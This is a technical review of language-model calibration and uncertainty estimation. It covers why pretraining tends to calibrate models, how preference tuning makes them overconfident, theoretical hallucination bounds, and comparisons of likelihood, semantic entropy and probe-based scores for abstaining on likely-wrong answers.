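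In both cases, each question must have one right answer, and the decoder must find a sequence close to the most probable one. The model must also give higher probability to meanings that are more likely to be right, and if the cut-off is calculated rather than fitted, those probabilities must match the actual chances of being right. A fixed answer format cannot guarantee this, because it depends on how developers trained the model.

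## Why pretraining can calibrate a model and preference tuning can undo it

For each token in its training documents, a base model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. The sum of these losses over an answer is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. This helps explain why the next-token probabilities of base models are often calibrated. It is less obvious that calibration should extend to meanings, because nothing in pretraining groups "Paris" with "It's Paris".

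In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose and test an explanation. They group every possible answer, usually by meaning, and ask whether the model is calibrated over meanings, that is, whether its confidence in the top meaning (its semantic confidence) matches how often that meaning is right.

### The gain from correcting a miscalibrated model

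Suppose that on the questions where a model is 70% confident, it is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment would then lower its loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every string with the top meaning by 9/14, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The top meaning falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Each wording keeps its share of its meaning's probability, so the loss changes only through the probabilities of the meanings. That part of the average loss was

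−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

and becomes

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds for any model, any grouping of answers and any set of questions. The model is perfectly calibrated over the groups if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss, where an adjustment changes the top group's probability by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence.

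They also prove an approximate version. For the logarithmic loss, it implies that a model with a calibration error of c could lower its loss by at least 2c². For an error of 0.1, this bound is 0.02, close to the reduction of 0.023 in the example. Because the gain shrinks with the square of the error, correcting an error of two percentage points lowers the loss by only about 0.0008, so training puts little pressure on errors that small.

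Kalai and colleagues give a shorter argument of the same type. They take every string to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply those strings' probabilities by a factor s, and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the model's total probability for those strings minus their true share of the text. Unless the two match, a small change in s lowers the loss. Matching at a single threshold is a weaker property than calibration at every level of confidence.

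### Whether training would find the correction

The theorem leaves open whether a real base model is calibrated, because a trained model could still have room for such an adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no gain that the model could easily learn to make. Earlier work on neural networks supports a version of this. If a small network can represent an adjustment, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves nothing to gain from it. Nobody has proved the assumption for language models as developers train them. It is fairly modest, however, because it does not require the best possible model, and even a model that knows very little can have no easy gains left.

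It remains to show that the adjustment is easy. To make a Paris-type answer less likely, a language model must start changing probabilities at the first token, which may be "It's". Let m be the multiplier for the top meaning, and let g be the probability that the answer will end up with that meaning if the model writes a particular token next. The new probability of that token is proportional to

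old probability × (1 + (m − 1)g)

For example, suppose a model's first token is "Paris" (probability 0.30), "It's" (0.50) or "Lyon" (0.20), and that "It's" leads to Paris 80% of the time and to Lyon otherwise. The total probability of Paris is then 0.70. With m = 9/14, the three first-token probabilities become 0.257, 0.476 and 0.267. After "It's", the same formula lowers the probability of Paris from 0.80 to 0.72. The new total for Paris is 0.257 + 0.476 × 0.72 = 0.60, as intended.

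The formula uses g at every step, so the model has to keep predicting what its own answer will be. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to g needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment. They do not prove that a model would learn this computation in training, and they call the whole explanation a conjecture. Under this conjecture, a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it does not know which answer is right. A model can easily predict its answer when asked for the capital of France, but it may be unable to predict its answer to a long arithmetic problem until it has worked through the steps.

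The explanation also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Calibration is an average over questions, so a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia can still be calibrated if 19 in 20 of the answers it gives that probability are right. TruthfulQA, a test made up of common misconceptions, selects for the wrong ones, and Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory.

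### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly from four families: Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google, Llama from Meta, and the models of the French company Mistral. They compared base models with "instruct" models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, school mathematics problems in words
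- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions selected because OpenAI's models found them hard

Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or (only for mathematics) a chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 (from the model's unaltered probabilities), grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE. The table summarizes more than 650 of these evaluations.

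| Model | Word or phrase | Sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | calibrated | calibrated | underconfident |
| Instruct | often overconfident | often overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only base models that answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Nearly all of them were, including those with under a billion parameters, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. The same base models were calibrated on math problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself did not prevent calibration.

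The base models' underconfidence after a chain of thought comes from how the study measures confidence. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. If such answers appeared in 60% of samples and were right 98% of the time, a system with a calculated threshold of 0.9 would wrongly withhold them.

Instruct models differ from base models in more than preference tuning, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B comes closer: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (more next-token training, on examples of good responses), and a version with the same fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This is consistent with the theory, which gives a reason to expect calibration only where training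 uses a loss like the logarithmic one. But this is a single line of models, and the theory does not imply that other kinds of training must destroy calibration.

The researchers also tested the condition about self-prediction. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small set of added weights to predict the distribution of the original model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where these predictions were poor, the original model was also poorly calibrated. This was the case with chains of thought, and with the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The result supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

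None of these tests measured the likelihood of a single written answer. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a string probability of 0.35 but a semantic confidence of 0.90. A calibrated base model can have this gap. The tests also measured only calibration, so they do not show how well the scores rank answers.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

Preference tuning replaces the next-token loss with a different objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the usual objective of RLHF, which is to find the model π that maximises

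average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from the new model π. It measures how far the new model has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

The best solution has a simple form. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, and define

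π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

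Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only other answer 0.4, the reward for the first is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) The odds of the first answer are multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.39, so they rise from 1.5 to 11.1 and its probability rises to 0.92. The model is now far more confident, but it is more accurate only if the answer with the higher reward is correct.

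The next table uses the same reward gap and β for many questions like this one. The reference model is calibrated, so its first choice is right on 60% of them.

| Which answer the reward favours | Average confidence | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.60 | 60% |
| Always the model's first choice | 0.92 | 60% |
| Either answer at random | 0.87 | 50% |
| The right answer 88% of the time | 0.88 | 88% |
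| Always the right answer | 0.88 | 100% |

Confidence rises by about the same amount in every case, while accuracy depends on how reliably the reward favors the right answer. Bayes' rule explains the row where they match. It updates a probability on new evidence by multiplying the odds by a factor. A factor of 7.39 is correct for evidence that, independently of the model's own choice, points to the right answer 88.1% of the time, since 0.881/0.119 is about 7.4. Tuning thus changes the odds as if the reward were evidence whose strength depends on the size of the reward gap and on β. If the reward is less reliable than that strength implies, the tuned model is overconfident.

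There is good reason to expect likelihood to be a weaker guide to correctness after preference tuning. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the odds that a person prefers one answer to another are exp(reward gap). A gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of people prefer the first answer. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the model's odds of writing that answer by 7.39, and the model writes it 92% of the time. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a tuned model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

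The reward can also favour confidence directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct.

A larger β weakens the effect. With β = 1, the first answer's probability rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. With no penalty, the optimum gives all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximising expected reward pushes probability towards one outcome, and the KL penalty only opposes this.

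The same pressure exists when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, as in much of the training of reasoning models. This reward favours correct answers on the training questions, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that it pushes models to concentrate their probability on very few answers, and that they stay extremely confident on unfamiliar questions where they are wrong. Reinforcement learning can avoid this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that adding a bounded proper scoring rule to the reward gives predictions that are both accurate and calibrated, because the reward then penalises unjustified confidence.

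All of this describes the optimum. Real training uses a limited model and imperfect data and stops before reaching the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### When one temperature can reverse the change

In one special case, tuning makes the model overconfident but loses no information. Suppose the reward for each answer is proportional to the reference model's own log-probability, r(y) = c log π_ref(y). The optimum becomes

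π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)

so every probability is raised to the same power and renormalised. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study this reward as a simple model of how a system might improve without outside feedback, and call the process sharpening.

With β = 0.1 and c = 0.493, the reward gap between answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 is again 0.2. Tuning raises each probability to the power 5.93 and renormalises, so 0.6 becomes 0.92 as before. On another question, where the answers have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the top answer rises to 0.9997. Dividing all the log-probabilities by 5.93 and renormalising restores both 0.6 and 0.8. Because the power is the same for every question, a single temperature, fitted once, corrects them all.

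This is an illustration, since rewards learned from people's preferences are not copies of the model's log-probabilities. If the reward gap were 0.2 on both questions, the probabilities of the top answers would rise to 0.92 and 0.97. Restoring the original probabilities would take a temperature of 5.9 for the first question and 2.4 for the second, so no single temperature could correct both, although the questions would still be ranked correctly. If the gap were 0.2 on the first question and zero on the second, the probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.80. The answer that was originally less certain would then rank higher, and no correction that preserves order could fix that.

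Huang and colleagues point out that sharpening acts on whole responses, while ordinary temperature sampling acts on each token separately. The two agree when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but generally differ for longer answers. Sharpening whole responses can also change which meaning is most likely. If one meaning has three wordings with probability 0.2 each and another has a single wording with probability 0.4, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the second meaning from 0.40 to 0.57.

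It is uncertain how close real training comes to pure sharpening. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites recent analyses in which the gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks look like sharpening, with probability concentrating on solutions the base model already favoured. Finding out how close preference tuning comes requires measuring models before and after it.

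### Calibrated models still state falsehoods

Even perfect calibration would not make a model's statements true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often a calibrated model states falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. Each training document contains at most one such fact, all of them are true, and the model writes without a prompt. Under some regularity conditions on the facts, with probability at least 99%,

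rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and the share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.

If 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a classical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good implies that about 20% of new true statements will be facts absent from the training data. A model that gave all its probability to facts in its training data would overstate how often they occur, so a calibrated model must give about 20% to statements outside that data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With a million documents, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the formula implies that a perfectly calibrated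 model generates falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing how often a model states a piece of information with how often it occurs in ordinary text, while Nakkiran and colleagues compare confidence in an answer with accuracy. The tests on base models are therefore not tests of Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Kalai and colleagues later extended the theorem to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know", using their single-threshold measure of calibration. The limit on the error rate is again roughly the share of training examples with a fact that appears only once. They also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to that limit.

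Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. In simple models that predict each word from the one before, trained on facts about films, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100%. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This worsened calibration but cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations of fine-tuned language models.

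The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. It also doesn't make falsehoods inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never states a falsehood, but it is badly miscalibrated as a model of ordinary text.

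A calibrated model can reach a similar result if a system withholds its low-confidence answers. A model with no information about Adam Kalai's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365. If it always answers with a date, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365, but its confidence will match how often it is right. That confidence is far below any sensible threshold, so the system will abstain.

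## How well likelihood separates right answers from wrong ones

A threshold reduces errors only if the answers below it are wrong more often than the answers above it. Researchers can check this for any finished model by comparing its confidence scores with the correctness of its answers, even if they don't know how the model was trained.

### Generate, score, grade, rank

In most of these experiments, a model answers questions with known answers, and one or more methods give each answer a confidence score. A grader then marks the answers, and the researchers calculate how well each method's scores rank right answers above wrong ones, usually with AUROC.

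Grading is the step most likely to go wrong. A free-form answer rarely matches the reference answer word for word, so a program has to judge whether the two agree, by counting shared words or using a second language model. Most of the questions have short factual answers because these are the easiest to grade, and it is uncertain whether the results extend to longer answers such as legal memos or treatment plans. Most of the models are small and open, so researchers can run them with little compute and read their token probabilities.

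Highly accurate models make few errors, so it is hard to measure how well a score detects them. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured how much a model's answers varied over five samples. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, this variation detected errors with an AUROC of 0.643. But with 130 prompts and few errors, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.514, barely better than chance, to 0.768.

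### Where likelihood does well

Multiple-choice questions avoid most grading problems, and because the answer is a single letter, they also avoid problems of wording and length. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) compared a model's highest probability for any option with whether its answer was right. The probabilities did not match the actual chances of being right, but they still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A designer should therefore fit the cut-off for such a model to data rather than calculate it.

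Free-form answers are a harder test. Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, on TriviaQA, elementary mathematics problems from SVAMP, and questions people had typed into Google. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from Llama. Each model gave both short-phrase and full-sentence answers. G-NLL used one answer per question, while the rival scores, including semantic entropy, used ten sampled answers.

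The researchers graded short-phrase answers both by shared words and with Llama 3.1 70B as a judge, but graded sentence answers only with the judge. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Answers and grading | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, shared words | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
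| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Across all 18 combinations of model, answer format and grader, G-NLL averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.690 for standard semantic entropy. The lead is small, but G-NLL takes far less compute. It scored highest in 13 combinations. The five exceptions were all three tests of the instruction-tuned 70B model, which is the closest of the six models to a commercial chatbot, and two tests of full-sentence answers from Falcon Mamba.

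Aichberger and colleagues also varied how the model generated the answer whose likelihood they measured. On TriviaQA, the likelihood of a randomly sampled answer was clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the likelihood of the greedy answer. Beam search, which follows several partial answers at once and finds more probable sequences, did slightly better than greedy decoding. This fits the derivation of G-NLL, which is based on the most probable sequence.

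The table also shows that no score does much better than chance on full sentences. For short phrases, changing the grader lowers the AUROC of every score by about 0.1, even though the answers and scores stay the same.

### When the grader and the score share a bias

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) analyses how grading errors affect AUROC. Errors unrelated to the confidence score push the AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any method, but errors related to the score can make one method look better or worse than it is.

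Length can create such a relationship. Sequence likelihood falls as an answer gets longer, and graders that count shared words also mark long answers down. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains all of the reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6. A common grading measure, the F1 score, combines the two:

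2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

Several studies count an answer as right only if its F1 score reaches 0.5, so this one would fail.

An invented example shows how much grading errors can distort AUROC. Suppose a model gives five short answers and five long ones, and three of each are right. A score that ranks answers only by length, with short ones first, has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the grader marks every long answer wrong, the measured AUROC of the same score rises to 0.86.

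Santilli and colleagues found a real case of this. They tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, on four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grader. When the grader compared an answer with the reference answer by shared words or numerical representations, answer length alone did about as well as some more sophisticated methods. When a language model judged the answers, length ranked last. To check which graders to trust, the researchers had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely.

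This bias probably explains little of the drop in the G-NLL experiments. Aichberger and colleagues counted shared words only for short phrases, where length varies little. Discrete semantic entropy, which ignores likelihoods, lost almost as much as G-NLL when the grader changed. A judge that makes more random errors would produce a similar drop.

Judge models also have biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one model both grades the answers and helps produce the confidence score, its errors in the two roles may coincide. In the G-NLL experiments, Llama 3.1 70B was both the judge and one of the models tested.

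### Ambiguous questions

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that likelihood was a worse measure of uncertainty on ambiguous questions, such as "When is Adam's birthday?", than on unambiguous ones. Counting how often sampled answers repeated gave considerably better calibration. These results counted an answer as right if it was correct under any reading. A stricter rule, which accepted only the answer to the intended reading, lowered the results but didn't change the ranking of the methods. The models tested are now several generations old, but *Why Don't You Know?* found a related weakness in newer ones.

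### Confident errors in four small models

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied abstention as well as ranking. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA; BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions based on research abstracts; and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice medical exam questions into open ones. They used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to choose thresholds and 15% for the final test. A language model graded the answers.

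The study compared two kinds of score. The first depends on how concentrated the model's output is, and includes length-normalised likelihood and discrete semantic entropy over ten samples. The second is a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations from just before it starts to answer to estimate the chance that the answer will be right. The researchers trained the probe on questions whose answers the grader had already marked, and also combined it with each of the other scores. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA.

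| Model | Accuracy | Length-normalised likelihood | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Probe and semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy scored higher than the probe for Llama but lower for Qwen. With only 150 test questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.05, so the gap for Qwen could be partly luck. Likelihood scored lowest for three of the models, and for Gemma it was no better than chance. Averaged over the four models, likelihood's AUROC was 0.65 on TriviaQA, 0.66 on BioASQ and 0.62 on MedicalQA.

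These figures look much worse for likelihood than the G-NLL results, but the two studies tested different scores. Phillips and colleagues divided the log-likelihood by the length of the answer, which Aichberger and colleagues advise against. The models also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from dividing by length.

For many TriviaQA questions, all ten of Qwen's sampled answers had the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was right or wrong. A system that relies on semantic entropy must therefore accept or reject all of these answers together. The most important finding is that the probe gave them different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

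Such errors limit how safe a system can become by abstaining more. On BioASQ, Ministral answered about half the questions correctly. With the entropy-based scores, its error rate could not fall below 15% unless it abstained on almost every question. When the researchers chose a threshold meant to meet a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above it. Adding the probe brought the error rate much closer to the target.

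### A good AUROC with no safe threshold

For Ministral on BioASQ, semantic entropy had a better AUROC than the combined score (0.811 against 0.791) but a worse excess area under the risk–coverage curve (0.132 against 0.114, where lower is better). An invented example shows how a score can be better at ranking answers but worse on safety.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. Two scores rank the answers as follows.

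| | Most confident group | The rest | AUROC | Lowest error rate with a useful number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 400 right, 100 wrong, all tied | 100 right, 400 wrong, all tied | 0.80 | 20% |
| Score B | 300 right, 0 wrong | 200 right, 500 wrong, in random order | 0.80 | 0% |

AUROC weights every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, wherever the two rank, but how well a strict threshold works depends almost entirely on the highest-ranked answers. A hospital that can tolerate a 5% error rate could use score B for the 300 highest-ranked answers but could not use score A at all.

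Phillips and colleagues therefore propose another measure, target calibration error. For each target error rate from 5% to 30%, they use one set of questions to find the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while meeting the target. They then apply that threshold to a second set and record the gap between the actual error rate and the target. The measure is the average of these gaps. On TriviaQA it was 0.084 for semantic entropy and 0.189 for likelihood, averaged over the models. On MedicalQA it was high for every score, and the best average was 0.411. The models answered fewer than a quarter of those questions correctly, so there were few right answers to find.

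Combining the probe with the other scores gave mixed results, although the paper concludes that it brings broad improvements. Adding the probe to likelihood raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairs of model and dataset. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five pairs, all with Qwen or Gemma, and lowered the target calibration error in only five. The probe helps when a score is weak or when a model repeats its errors, as Qwen does, but it can make a stronger score worse.

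### Larger comparisons disagree about the best score

In a broader benchmark, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The models answered trivia questions, school mathematics problems and short programming problems, both directly and after written reasoning. The paper scored the methods on seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage. Results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first, but two methods, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both sample several answers and compare them in pairs, without needing token probabilities. Deg measures how much the answers disagree on average, and EigV estimates how many different meanings they contain.

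Larger models also had lower uncertainty on every method that allowed the comparison. This may be a sign that they know more, but lower uncertainty does not by itself make a score better at picking out errors.

Sampling also worked better than token-level scores for models that take images as well as text. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 such models. Its best token-level score, the entropy of the model's most uncertain token, had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.09 lower than a refined form of semantic entropy that accounts for how similar the sampled answers are.

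The results differ for longer outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models* (Panov, 2025) gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions, summaries and translations. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting the least confident outputs helps no more than rejecting at random, and 1 if it helps as much as possible.

| Score | Questions | Summaries | Translations |
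|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| CoCoA | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Each figure is the mean for the two models. Semantic entropy almost fails on summaries, probably because two good summaries of the same article seldom mean exactly the same thing, so nearly every sample forms its own group. Length normalisation, which Aichberger and colleagues found harmful, helps on all three tasks here. CoCoA, which multiplies a likelihood score by the average difference between the answer and other samples, has the best overall average. Likelihood can thus improve a sampling-based score even where it is not the best score alone.

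For computer programs, the AUROC depends heavily on how "the same answer" is defined. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four commercial models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. When a language model judged which programs were equivalent, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. The researchers instead ran ten sampled programs on the same inputs and measured how far the others' results differed from the first's, which raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.84.

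### Which commercial models reveal their token probabilities

A system can use likelihood only if the model's provider discloses it. Aichberger and colleagues wrote that commercial services typically do, but this is no longer true of many leading models.

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with software written for OpenAI's, but Anthropic says in its guide that it ignores requests for token probabilities. It also says that most such unsupported requests produce no error message, so a developer may not notice at first that the probabilities are missing.

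Google has withdrawn token probabilities from some models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply confirmed that this was intended and applied to all 3.x models.

At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, users got the probabilities of the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for the runner-up tokens often failed. One quoted error message reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces this restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

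Developers can switch reasoning off in some newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide. If probabilities are still available only with reasoning off, those two models never return them. EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models, does list requests for probabilities as rejected by Astra. Where switching reasoning off does make the probabilities available, they are for an answer produced without reasoning, which may be worse than the one the user would otherwise have received.

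Anyone who runs an open model can still read all its probabilities. For closed models, the main substitutes are repeated sampling and asking the model how confident it is. Arana and colleagues obtained AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.80 with five samples per prompt on two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses stated confidence because this method works for any model that can reply in text. But stated confidence can be nearly useless. In the study of models that take images, 80.7% of the usable replies gave the highest possible confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

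### Results that may not carry over

A score can do well on a test because it reflects how hard the questions are, even if it doesn't reflect whether a given answer is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares four measures based on token probabilities with the correctness of answers from five reasoning models, on three mathematics and science benchmarks. The probabilities already carried information about the question's difficulty early in a response, but information about whether the response was right came mostly near the end.

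A score's AUROC can change with the mix of questions. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy questions, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.81. If the system later receives only hard questions, the score's AUROC falls to 0.5.

A high likelihood can even count against an answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) fits a formula that predicts which answers are right from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer token. In all four reasoning models, this log-probability had a negative weight, so with the other signals held fixed, a higher value lowered the predicted chance that the answer was right. The weight was positive in three of four models without reasoning. The paper suggests that a reasoning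 model settles on an answer before writing it, so the answer token's log-probability mostly reflects how firmly the model has settled.

The same paper tests whether the fitted formula works on datasets that weren't used to fit it. The best single signal was agreement between samples. Across all five datasets, including the one used for fitting, the formula improved on agreement by an average of 0.0118. On the other four, the average change was −0.0003, and the formula did worse than agreement for five of the eight models.

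One pair in that study was the same 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on and off. The weight changed from −0.176 to 0.129, so reasoning is a plausible cause of the reversal. Most comparisons of finished models don't isolate a single difference like this. The four models that Phillips and colleagues tested differed in developer, size, training data and tuning, and any of these could explain why Qwen repeated its errors so consistently.

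## Models compared before and after preference tuning

To learn how tuning affects a model's confidence, researchers have to compare the same model before and after tuning. Several teams have done this since 2022, mostly with open models of about 7 billion parameters. Nearly all measured calibration but few measured ranking, so much of their work is only indirect evidence about selection with a fitted cut-off.

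### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's own models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The base models read a question with lettered options and answered with a letter, so probability was not split among different wordings of the same answer. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including TruthfulQA. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

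The paper also describes a quick experiment on models that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models appeared badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three separate sets of questions. One would expect this result if tuning had changed the probabilities in much the same way on every question, as in the sharpening example. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

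Preference tuning worsened calibration, and the paper reports no ranking measure for the tuned models. The temperature adjustment that repaired calibration suggests that much of the ranking survived, because it softens confidence values but hardly reorders them. If the softened values match accuracy over a wide range, the original values must already have been higher for answers that were more likely to be correct. This evidence is indirect because the plots include the probability of every option, not only the chosen one.

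The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a similar comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. OpenAI plotted the model's confidence in each option against how often that option was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration much worse. The average score on a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% after RLHF, so the model does not seem to have lost knowledge. OpenAI did not report how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, or which part of post-training worsened calibration.

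*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence figures GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after temperature scaling, so scaling may not have been enough to correct the probabilities. The comparison covers only the tuned model, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error came from tuning.

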